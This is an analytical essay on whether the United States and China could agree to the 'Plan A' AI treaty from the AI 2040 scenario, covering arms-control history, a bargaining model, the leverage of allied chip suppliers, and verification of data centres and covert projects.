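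The preparation took much longer, however. In 1954 an American bomb test showered a Japanese fishing crew with radioactive dust, and people in many countries began to worry about fallout. Formal talks on a test ban opened in 1958. By the time of the crisis, diplomats had spent four years on the question and knew where they disagreed. Their worst disagreement was over inspections on each other's territory, which the treaty avoided by still allowing underground tests. The treaty came nine years after the 1954 test. *AI 2040* allows about three years for an agreement that depends on far more intrusive inspection.

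The case therefore supports Alexander's argument that a crisis favours whoever has a plan ready, but it also shows that the plan had to be modest. The alert channel in the 2026 dialogue can be read as the counterpart of the hotline. Neither government has proposed a counterpart of the test ban, meaning a narrow limit that each side could check from outside.

The Baruch Plan is the strongest evidence against relying on fear to create political will. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, with powers of inspection and punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first and would not give up its veto, and the plan failed. Leaders on both sides had just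 seen what the weapon could do to a city, but they feared each other at least as much as they feared the bomb, and the order of the steps determined which side would be vulnerable in the meantime.

Even an American president who commits to an agreement may not be able to deliver it. Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in 1996. The Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 senators voting for it when 67 were needed. Opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small secret tests and that the United States could keep its arsenal reliable without testing. An AI treaty would raise some of the same doubts about whether the other side is hiding something and whether restraint will make America weaker.

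For at least 25 years after the defeat, the United States still kept to the testing moratorium it had begun in 1992. A president can also make some agreements without the Senate, as with the hotline, so a failed ratification need not end all restraint. But an agreement that rests on one president's authority is easier for the next to abandon, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal.

### Whether a committed president could deliver

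A nuclear test ban was easier to carry out in one respect, because governments owned the weapons. An American president who wanted to stop testing had to give orders only to his own agencies. Scher lists private ownership among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. He also compares AI with the refrigerant chemicals that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while the chipmaker Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion when he spoke. The comparison is loose, because one figure is the size of a market and the other is the value of a company's shares, but far more money is available to fight an AI treaty than was available to fight the ozone treaty.

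Friedman lists private ownership, along with Congress, the courts and the Senate, among the reasons the United States isn't a unitary actor. "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus", he writes. He also denies that governments have a general reserve of competence to draw on once they are frightened enough. *AI 2040* tries to make up for the state's lack of expertise by publishing the companies' research so that outsiders can judge it. Friedman accepts that this may reduce how much an agency needs to know, but outside experts cannot give the agency legal authority, a way to settle disputes or the power to enforce its decisions.

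The American response to Pearl Harbor is a partial counterexample to his argument. After the attack in December 1941, Congress gave the president sweeping powers within weeks, and by February 1942 the car industry had stopped making civilian cars. Fear did create administrative capacity then, in private firms. Rodriguez and Cox also quote Kokotajlo saying that Plan A would look less like a signed treaty than like the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. But Congress had declared war by then, and almost nobody disputed that the country was under attack. An AI incident would probably have to be much worse than the one at Hugging Face to produce that kind of agreement, and an incident that bad might come too late to be useful.

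Today's capacity is small. The main federal office for testing advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress give it at least $84 million a year, and a bipartisan draft bill would authorise $100 million. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware to verify a deal would cost billions. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an earlier AI Futures Project piece, recommended that within two or three years the government learn what is happening inside AI companies and prepare to coordinate with adversaries. Both steps are useful whether or not a deal follows, and they address Friedman's objection better than the scenario does because they don't depend on a wise president.

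It is harder to say whether the companies would comply. Scher expects most owners of large chip clusters to report them because firms mostly obey the law, with whistleblowers and the police to deal with the rest. That is reasonable once a law exists, but passing one may be hard. Congress did almost nothing on AI in 2025 apart from an act on non-consensual intimate images, while technology companies spent hundreds of millions countering regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026*. The companies' recent support for a slowdown is a real change, but no government yet has the power they have endorsed, and they have an obvious reason to prefer one that binds their competitors. Their support won't be tested until they face a bill that would hurt their own business.

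### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that one of his possible regrets about the scenario is that "nothing important" happens in it until the deal with China. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, along with some other modest reforms, but the race continues. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come before the deal, for three reasons. China is more likely to agree if America is already carrying out a good version of the rules. A domestic law may be easier to get than an international agreement. And many Americans want AI regulated regardless of what China does.

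People who favour a hard line on China usually argue that America cannot restrain its companies until it knows China will do the same. Kokotajlo thinks the politics work the other way round. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, he adds that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If so, going first would put America at less of a disadvantage than it appears to. But he puts the American lead at only about six months, and China could close that gap by copying during a slowdown. Chinese companies would then have nobody left to copy, but they could still do their own research. The argument therefore best supports a limited slowdown at home, with an invitation to China to match it before the lead is gone.

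The test ban offers some support for this order. In June 1963, before the negotiations that produced the treaty, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other countries did not. The promise was easy to reverse, and the treaty followed within two months. Other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from far away, which helped. China would find it much harder to check a promise to stop a training run inside a private data centre, so an American law would need to let outsiders see that companies were obeying it.

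The revision also fits public opinion better than the original. Voters who worry about jobs and about a government without a plan can support domestic rules without first accepting a theory about superintelligence and China. The revision would also give the state some of the legal authority and trained staff that Friedman says it lacks, before it had to use them in front of Chinese inspectors. But it would still require political will, and would require it earlier and from Congress, which has so far acted less than the White House.

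After the scenario came out, someone asked in a forum post titled *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* what bills existed to put it into practice. Kokotajlo's wish list includes chip tracking, whistleblower protections and limits on how companies use their compute. One such limit would require that 80 percent of compute serve customers and only 20 percent go to research and development, which would directly slow the automation of AI research. The most serious bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in June 2026, and Transformer doubted that it would get far. It would mainly require companies to be transparent, much like existing state laws. Even if it passed in full, it would resemble the 2027 act in *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo says does not change the race.

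## Whether the United States and China would both accept the terms

A president who wanted a deal, and could get the country to carry it out, would still need terms that both governments prefer to racing. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of this kind of problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute a territory, and one would win a war over it 60 percent of the time. Both would lose lives and money by fighting, so both would do better to split the territory about 60 to 40 without a war. Each would accept a little less than that share to avoid the losses of war, so a range of splits would work. The bargaining range is the set of terms that every party prefers to having no agreement.

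Fearon asked why states fight even though there is usually a range of settlements both sides would prefer to war. He argued that rational leaders might fight because each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it, because neither can promise to keep the terms once the balance of power shifts, or because they can't divide what they are fighting over. An AI race could involve all three. The problem of keeping promises mostly affects how long a deal would last, but the other two affect whether the countries could reach one.

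### An illustrative bargaining model

A simple model shows what the range depends on. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose the winner of an AI race gets all the benefits of advanced AI, which are worth 1 in total, and the loser gets nothing. The race ends in a shared catastrophe, worth 0 to everybody, with probability r. If it doesn't, the United States wins with probability p. A deal carries its own risk of catastrophe, d, and gives the United States a share s of the benefits. Then:

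- The United States accepts if s(1 − d) ≥ p(1 − r).
- China accepts if (1 − s)(1 − d) ≥ (1 − p)(1 − r).

If p is 0.7, r is 0.3 and d is 0.1, racing is worth 0.49 to the United States and 0.21 to China, while a deal leaves 0.9 for them to divide. The United States needs at least 54 percent of that and China at least 23 percent, so both would accept a deal if s, the United States' share, is between about 0.54 and 0.77. The table applies the same rule to different beliefs.

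| Case | US view of its own chance | China's view of its own chance | r | d | Values of s that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared beliefs, risky race | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.54–0.77 |
| Shared beliefs, fairly safe race | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | None |
| Both overconfident | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Only China thinks the race fairly safe | 0.7 | 0.3 | US 0.3, China 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.54–0.68 |
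| Only the US thinks the race fairly safe | 0.7 | 0.3 | US 0.05, China 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.74–0.77 |

If both governments hold the same beliefs, p cancels out when the two conditions are added together. Acceptable terms then exist whenever r is at least as large as d, and the range of those terms has width (r − d)/(1 − d). A bigger American lead moves this range upwards without narrowing it. The range narrows if the two governments disagree about the lead. When both are overconfident, their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 120 percent, and the range would vanish if the total reached about 129 percent.

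The "fairly safe race" case assumes that a government which sees little danger in racing still sees a 10 percent danger in the deal. That is debatable, but a government might hold both views if it feared that its rival would use the deal as cover for something reckless. If it put d at 0.02 instead, any s from 0.68 to 0.71 would work, which still leaves negotiators very little room.

The last two rows show that the leader's belief in the danger matters more than the follower's. The leader gives up a larger expected gain by signing, so its demands increase more than the follower's when that gain looks safe.

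Much of the disagreement about whether terms exist is therefore about how dangerous AI is. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said that loss of control is more likely than not under race conditions, and he put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent. With r at 0.5 and d at 0.15, any s from 0.41 to 0.82 works, and even two very overconfident governments could find terms. Someone who puts both risks at a few percent will find almost no range of s that works. Kokotajlo replies to such sceptics that loss of control isn't the only danger. A president who is sure he can control his AIs should still worry that frightened rivals would start a world war before he got to use them, and in the model that risk also belongs in r.

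### Who thinks it is ahead

*AI 2040* argues that China would sign because it is losing the AI race. In the July 2026 text, the AI Futures Project gives the United States a significant lead in AI by 2029 and a compute advantage that will make the lead grow. In the model, this lead does less to bring about an agreement than the argument suggests, because it makes China willing to settle for less but also makes the United States ask for more. The lead makes an agreement more likely only if both governments agree on who is behind.

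As of November 2026, it seems that the United States and China would not both accept the terms. President Trump says that America is leading "by a lot" and that "whoever wins SI wins", using SI (super intelligence) as his name for AI (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The second remark is close to Fearon's case of a thing that can't be divided. McGuire agrees that the United States is ahead but says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that he thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear at present.

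The critical essay *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will fall behind at all. It puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and is unsure whether it will grow. China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots, drones and many other technologies. Even if the American lead lasted and eight months were enough for dominance, Chinese leaders would have to see that coming in time. The essay doubts that a rising and confident power would decide within a few years that only one of the most invasive deals in history could save it.

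Kokotajlo conceded much of this in his reply. The argument that China would want a deal is much weaker if China catches up or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he added that the United States would then have more reason to want one, because the side that is falling behind always has more to gain. This works if Washington notices that its lead is disappearing, but if each government expects to win, neither will think it is falling behind.

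He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously now and probably think that time is on their side. As long as they hold both views, they won't want a deal. More incidents like the attack on Hugging Face might convince them of the danger, or they might conclude that America's compute will keep it ahead and that superintelligence is coming too soon for them to wait. Asked which side was less likely to want a deal, he said, without much confidence, the United States. Americans are more likely to worry about losing control, but a country in the lead is also more likely to think that things are going fine. Most critics of the scenario concentrate on Beijing, but the last row of the table suggests that Washington may be the bigger obstacle.

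The two countries may not be racing for the same thing. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as competing "on a different axis", by spreading cheap open models that are nearly as good as the best and by reducing its dependence on foreign technology. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) predicts that China will do best in applications, since it already beats America in most areas of advanced manufacturing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that the race narrative may be wrong about China's priorities, and argues that the narrative is undermining international cooperation.

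If these accounts are right, Chinese leaders can trail at the frontier for years without feeling that they are losing, which weakens *AI 2040*'s argument. But it might make a deal easier, because two parties who want different things can often both be satisfied. For example, America could keep an edge in the strongest models while China gets chips and markets for its applications. Such a deal would stop working once Beijing decided that superintelligence would matter more than anything else.

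Better information would help, but neither side has much reason to supply it. A government that admits it is behind weakens its bargaining position, and one that reveals how far ahead it is may frighten its rival. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. It is a collection of papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when states are guessing about each other's abilities and intentions, and that a faster and more transparent race might therefore be more stable. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

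Kreps's remedy would speed up the race and leave negotiators less time. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads competitors to cut corners. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their research, which would settle who is ahead, but only after the governments had signed.

### What each side would concede

Under Plan A, the main thing the United States would give up is its lead in algorithms. Chinese firms could read how American companies train their models and catch up. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this is "a serious concession to China" and part of the reason he finds Chinese consent plausible. The United States would keep its lead in compute, and the deal would lock in some of it. Kokotajlo has no strong view on the exact balance and expects negotiators to add and remove concessions until both sides accept the result.

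Friedman doubts that both countries could accept the same terms. He argues that access to American research and time to catch up would attract Beijing but make the deal unacceptable to Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage more as containment than as arms control.

Friedman is right that every concession leaves one side worse off, since raising s always leaves less for China. But that doesn't show that no split would suit both governments. To rule out every split, he would also need to show that the governments see little danger in racing, that they are badly overconfident, or that they dislike the deal for reasons that no split can fix. His point about Washington is stronger against Alexander's argument in Astral Codex Ten that China would gain from a deal because an enforced tie favours the side that is losing. The other side may refuse a tie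 for that very reason. In the first row of the table, an even split gives the United States 0.45, while racing is worth 0.49. Plan A's compute advantage is therefore almost necessary for American consent, unless Washington comes to think racing is much more dangerous than that row assumes.

Better verification lowers d, which leaves more for both sides to share. In the "fairly safe race" case, this opened a narrow bargaining range where none had existed. Friedman's claim that verification can't create a bargaining range where one side finds the distribution of benefits unacceptable is therefore a little too strong, though verification can't do much when both governments expect to win.

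Kokotajlo's account of the concession is hard to reconcile with his assumption, in the same interview, that Chinese intelligence has penetrated all the American AI companies and is getting their ideas for free. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also says that one country's advances soon spread to the other or get stolen. If so, America would give up less by publishing the research than it appears to, which ought to reassure Washington, but China would also have less reason to sign.

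Chips are the other obvious thing to trade. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said in November that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Washington does allow some sales under licence. Brundage suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on keeping agreed safety standards, and adding rewards such as early access to commercial AI. A country that refused could face tariffs and embargoes. In the model, rewards increase the value of signing, while sanctions reduce the value of racing.

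Kokotajlo thinks the existing controls have probably made a deal less likely. Some people say the controls have made China less open to one. He thinks smuggling matters more, because a government that doesn't know where its own chips are can't prove that it has declared them all, even if it wants to. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

The parties could also disagree about how much each is putting at risk. Under mutually assured compute destruction, each side can wreck the other's newly built data centres, but the damage may not be equal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by triggering the destruction, so American politicians would object to the deal. Negotiators could reduce the imbalance by exposing less American compute, but then China would have less protection against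 an American breakout.

### Sovereignty and Chinese policy

Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might accept everything Kokotajlo says about the danger and still refuse the terms. He accuses *AI 2040* of an "awakening" theory of politics, in which Beijing agrees once it understands what is at stake. He thinks the Party could prefer a weaker AI industry of its own to a stronger international one that exposed sensitive research, limited military development and loosened the Party's control.

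This objection is harder to answer than the one about concessions, because a better split doesn't restore the lost control. In the first row of the table, a deal produces 0.9 to share and racing produces 0.7, so the total gain from signing is 0.2. If China's leaders valued the control they would lose at 0.2, the only acceptable split would be at 0.54. If U.S. leaders were also reluctant to give up control, no split would be acceptable to both sides.

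Plan A reduces this drawback somewhat by having no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others check that it does. But the plan also requires total transparency about frontier research, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of technological self-reliance.

Official Chinese statements express both worry about AI and attachment to sovereignty. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that AI should always remain under human control and that all countries have an equal right to develop it. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. Plan A's open research would fit these positions well, but a permanent American advantage in compute would contradict them. A Chinese negotiator could hardly accept that advantage without a large concession in return,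 or at least a promise that it would shrink.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined other Chinese and Western researchers in Beijing in signing a statement on red lines for AI, one of which was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That is close to Plan A's central rule against intelligence explosions. Some Chinese experts therefore support a similar rule, but they don't decide what the Party will give up for it.

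Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reached an agreement that required neither side to give up much. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Biden had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. Rediff reported that the Chinese state news agency quoted Xi as wanting the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the military understanding.

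Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview insisted that America must stay ahead. According to Frudd, Trump told a reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about Plan A, which would require both governments to give up things they care about.

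Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues offers another reason for China to hold out. He argues that AGI is very unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. A country that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade and can resist blackmail over its vital interests, even if its enemy has far better AI. There are too many ways to deliver a nuclear weapon for an attacker to block them all, and a disarming first strike is too complicated to test in advance. If he is right, losing the race would be bad for China, but it would still be a power.

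The model can allow for this by giving the loser of the race 20 percent of the benefits, which moves the range from 0.54–0.77 to about 0.48–0.70. A deal is as possible as before, but China can demand more. Fearon says, however, that he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own goals. In his chapter he argues against panic about the other country's AI, but leaves open how much each country should fear its own.

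Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspections would reveal too much. Nuclear facilities are distinctive and largely separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Civilian and military AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military AI recognisable through special hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Companies would join to sell to governments at a premium and to avoid exclusion from large markets.

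The cartel would be much easier for both governments to accept than Plan A because it limits no one's progress. That also makes it a weak substitute, since a company could meet every standard for labelling military systems and still start an intelligence explosion in a civilian data centre. *AI 2040* would answer the "dead zone" argument by pointing to compute, since frontier training needs large, visible sites even if its products look alike. This makes monitoring easier to target, but the sites would still hold some of the most valuable secrets in either economy.

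Even if the two governments agree on terms, those terms may differ from the ones Plan A proposes. Under the plan, companies would keep no record of some of the questions users ask AI systems, to protect people from surveillance. A commenter on the essay asked why China would agree to that version when it could have the same deal without the privacy rules. The two governments could drop the rules, leaving the public less protected, and neither would object. Kokotajlo accepted that the deal might become more authoritarian, but said the same was true of the alternatives. He also said that Plan A would still work with far more private use of AI than it currently allows, so the privacy rules could be strengthened if a negotiator asked for it.

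### The other countries at the table

The United States and China can't carry out the deal alone, because important parts of the chip industry are in other countries. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, describes the factories that make AI chips as being in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". He expects other countries to settle for observer status, with little or no vote, in return for a share of the benefits. Kokotajlo, who gives them a larger role, told 80,000 Hours that the two powers would consult others from the start and bring most major countries into a consortium within a year or two, but he admitted that the team "handwave" over how those negotiations would go.

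Friedman objects that these governments have interests and leverage of their own. He expects them to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and industrial profits. The last column of the table below is an inference from applying his list to each government.

| Party | What it can withhold | What it might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | The factories that make most of the world's most advanced chips | A security guarantee, and no Chinese inspectors in its factories |
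| Netherlands | The machines that print the finest chip patterns, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes | Compensation for lost sales and a say over export rules |
| South Korea | Much of the specialised memory that AI chips need | Access to frontier models and protection for its chipmakers |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and chemicals | Security guarantees and a share of new production |
| European Union | A large market and the power to regulate it | A vote on safety rules and room for its own AI companies |
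| Host states such as Canada and Mongolia | Land, power and permission to build | Payment, control over the sites and protection if the deal fails |

Taiwan is the hardest case. China claims the island, and Plan A has both the United States and China take part in auditing the supply of chips. Taiwan would be letting officials from a government that threatens it audit its most valuable industry. It would also have reason to fear that the United States might bargain away some of Taiwan's protection. Its chip factories give it a way to resist.

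Export controls offer some evidence on how such negotiations go. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, but needed Japan and the Netherlands to do the same for the policy to work. Both announced rules in early 2023 that took effect that summer and autumn. The United States succeeded, which supports Alexander's view of its influence. But it took most of a year to get a limited measure from two allies, and Plan A would require far more from many more governments.

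Payments to indispensable suppliers would have to come out of what the two main parties gain. In the first row of the model, the United States needs 54 percent of the benefits and China 23 percent, which leaves about 22 percent for everybody else. When both powers are overconfident, only about 7 percent is left. Each supplier could try to claim most of the remainder by threatening to hold up the deal. But a small country that refused would face pressure from both superpowers, and its alternative is a race in which it gets no vote. Kokotajlo argues that people outside the United States should be terrified of that outcome. So most suppliers would probably settle for less than their leverage suggests, but only after negotiations that *AI 2040* largely leaves out.

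The host states would take on a different kind of risk. Destroying data centres in third countries would mean an attack or a forced shutdown on Canadian or Mongolian soil over a quarrel between two other countries, though Kokotajlo calls it relatively bloodless. Friedman complains that the plan treats the hosts as convenient locations. Mongolia, which lies between China and Russia, would have to decide whether American investment justified giving China the right to destroy data centres on its territory, and Canada would face the same question about the United States.

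## What has to be verifiable before anyone signs

Even an agreement whose terms suit both governments is worth little to one of them if the other can break it undetected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, notes that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell that others are complying. They need to catch only serious breaches, early enough to respond. Suppose a covert project (AI development that a party hides from the others in breach of the agreement) would need eighteen months to build a dangerous system, and the other side would need six months to stop it. Inspectors would then have to find the project within its first year.

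The International Atomic Energy Agency aims its nuclear inspections at noticing within about a month if a country diverts enough separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb, because turning that material into a weapon could take only weeks. AI has no agreed figure of this kind, so scenario writers have to estimate how much compute a cheater could hide and how fast the hidden project would advance.

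The parties must also decide what to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists claims that one party might have to prove to another, such as what a training run involved, whether the developer applied agreed safety tests, what the tests found and how people use the finished model. A country can prove these things about the sites it has declared. Inspectors also need to know that it has no large undeclared sites, which they cannot establish with instruments inside declared data centres.

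### Plan A's sequence and its numbers

Plan A's first step, controlling new chips, is the easiest, because only a few factories make them and auditors can watch those. Tracing existing chips is only slightly harder, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most of them sit in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Customer records from chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC can be used to find most of the rest. All the chips then go to audited data centres, called "whitesites".

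The last step is to publish the companies' research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post, calls this the "beating heart" of the scheme, since the two countries would decide what to regulate by looking at each other's research. A chip count shows only how much computation a company can do, so outsiders need to see the research to judge whether the company is using that computation for something dangerous.

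None of this looks expensive. Kokotajlo expects the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion. According to 80,000 Hours, it would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. For a $10 billion site, that is $10 million to $100 million.

The harder estimates concern cheating. *Additional research for Plan A*, published the day after the scenario, lists the scenario team's open questions. Readers there and on the AI Futures Project blog quoted the scenario's figures for covert projects. The unit in the fourth row is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

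| Estimate in July 2026 | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips that inspectors could trace | 98.5 percent | Astral Codex Ten |
| AI compute in large data centres that owners could declare | About 99 percent | 80,000 Hours |
| World AI compute that China could divert, starting a year before the deal, without giving the US unambiguous evidence | 0.1–1.4 percent (80 percent interval) | *Additional research for Plan A* |
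| Median size of the diverted stock | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | *Additional research for Plan A* |
| Chance that a covert project wins, in the branch where China tries one | Below 10 percent | AI Futures Project |

The figures measure slightly different things but are consistent. The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors would miss is just above the top of the interval for what China could divert, so it is a reasonable worst case to plan for.

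A covert project probably loses in the scenario because it has so little compute. In the branch where China cheats, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those are used for AI research, so the legal projects have about 200 times as much compute as the covert one. The 500,000 figure is more favorable to the inspectors than the median estimate of 1.5 million, which one author told readers doesn't yet allow for the chance of detection. Even with 1.5 million, though, the covert project would have less than a sixtieth of the legal projects' compute.

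According to the scenario, a covert project would not be worth trying. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog disagrees, because slowing the United States down could be a goal in itself, and China would achieve that whether or not its secret project succeeded. But signing the agreement would slow the United States down even if China never cheated. The slowdown is therefore a reason for China to sign and for the United States to hesitate, but not a reason for China to cheat.

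The conclusion has another weakness. A low chance of success deters a government only if failure would hurt it enough. If a covert project has a 5 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of getting caught, cheating is still worthwhile for a government that values victory at more than ten times the penalty. Leaders who believe that superintelligence decides everything might well value it that highly, and they are also the most likely to want a deal.

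*Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and differing intuitions within the team. One author is more definite about timing, writing that things look very good if the deal begins a year before AI can automate coding, as in the scenario, but that covert projects become much more worrying if it begins later. If AI advances as fast as Kokotajlo now expects, a deal signed in 2029 would come after that point, and the estimate of less than 10 percent would no longer apply.

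### A cap on computation and a ban on research

The MIRI draft treaty caps the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and requires neither for smaller runs. The cap is low enough to prohibit repeating the training runs of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

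An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would reach the cap in about 23 days, and the 500,000 hidden chips in Plan A's cheating branch would reach it in just over an hour. Plan A can tolerate a hidden stock of that size because its legal projects keep advancing faster than the covert one. Under a halt, the legal projects stop advancing, so a covert project could catch up given enough time, and inspectors have to find a larger share of the chips. Plan A has the same problem once it pauses in the mid-2030s. In the scenario, both governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, but they would need much of that confidence when the pause begins.

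The draft treaty also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Without the ban, the cap would become less effective every year as better algorithms achieved more with the same computation. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, among other methods.

A research ban is much harder to verify than a chip count. An inspector who knows how many chips the factories shipped can compare that number with the chips found and work out how many are missing. There is no similar record of researchers' ideas, so an inspector who finds no forbidden research can't tell whether there was none or the search missed it. The same result can also make a model both safer and more capable, so someone has to decide whether the ban covers it.

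The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development of biological weapons but provided no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected this, but they learned the programme's scale only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. The hope in the MIRI draft is that insiders would reveal violations, and here one eventually did, but it took about fifteen years. AI researchers may talk sooner, especially if they fear what they are building, but signing a treaty on that assumption alone would be rash.

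### How ready the tools are

Neither country will trust a chip that the other has made or tampered with, so the near-term designs try to do without mutually trusted chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting simple devices called network taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. Each tap computes a hash of the data that passes, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data and can't be used to reconstruct it. The auditor can later pick a fingerprint and demand the original data. The operator can't substitute more innocent data, because its fingerprint wouldn't match.

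*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, adds further steps. Several different trusted computers repeat a sample of the work to check whether the data centre ran what its operator claims. Inspectors also account for the site's total computing capacity and have its memory wiped to limit undeclared work.

A data centre's outside cables are easier to monitor than the links between chips inside the building. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of tapping the outside cables is less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the data centre. The internal links carry far more data, and he expects that monitoring them would have to start small and expand. Inference (running a finished model) is also easier to check than training. A reply under *A system overview for near term low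 trust AI compute*, a forum copy of the working paper, suggests starting with inference and auditing models after the fact until training checks are ready.

Work on verification is at an early stage, by its builders' own account. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo was building a pilot in mid-2026 on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A rack holds a few dozen chips, and Plan A would have to cover the equivalent of about 200 million. Another company, Lucid Computing, was then running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including the failures. The field is also small. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a planning workshop of about 40 people, including one from the AI Futures Project.

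Friedman reports that *AI 2040*'s own verification assessment is no more encouraging. He says it concedes that many essential systems don't exist yet and lists core work on physical inspection, protection against leaks, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The scenario still goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Alexander is more optimistic, writing in Astral Codex Ten that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare. He discloses that he has recommended grants to groups building it.

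Both could be right, because a verification regime needs more than a working device. Well-funded engineers may be able to get a tap working in a test centre within one to two years. Each government's security services would then have to satisfy themselves that the device wasn't spying on them, and somebody would have to mass-produce it and install it in every large data centre. A crash programme would shorten the engineering more than it would shorten the negotiations.

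The United States and the Soviet Union had similar trouble with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests. They signed it in 1974, but it did not come into force until 1990, largely because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the two governments then agreed on detailed checking rules. The experiment was quick once both sides wanted it. Amodo cites it as a model. American and Chinese engineers could run an equivalent for AI before any deal, for instance by trying to fool each other's equipment in a test data centre. IFP similarly recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

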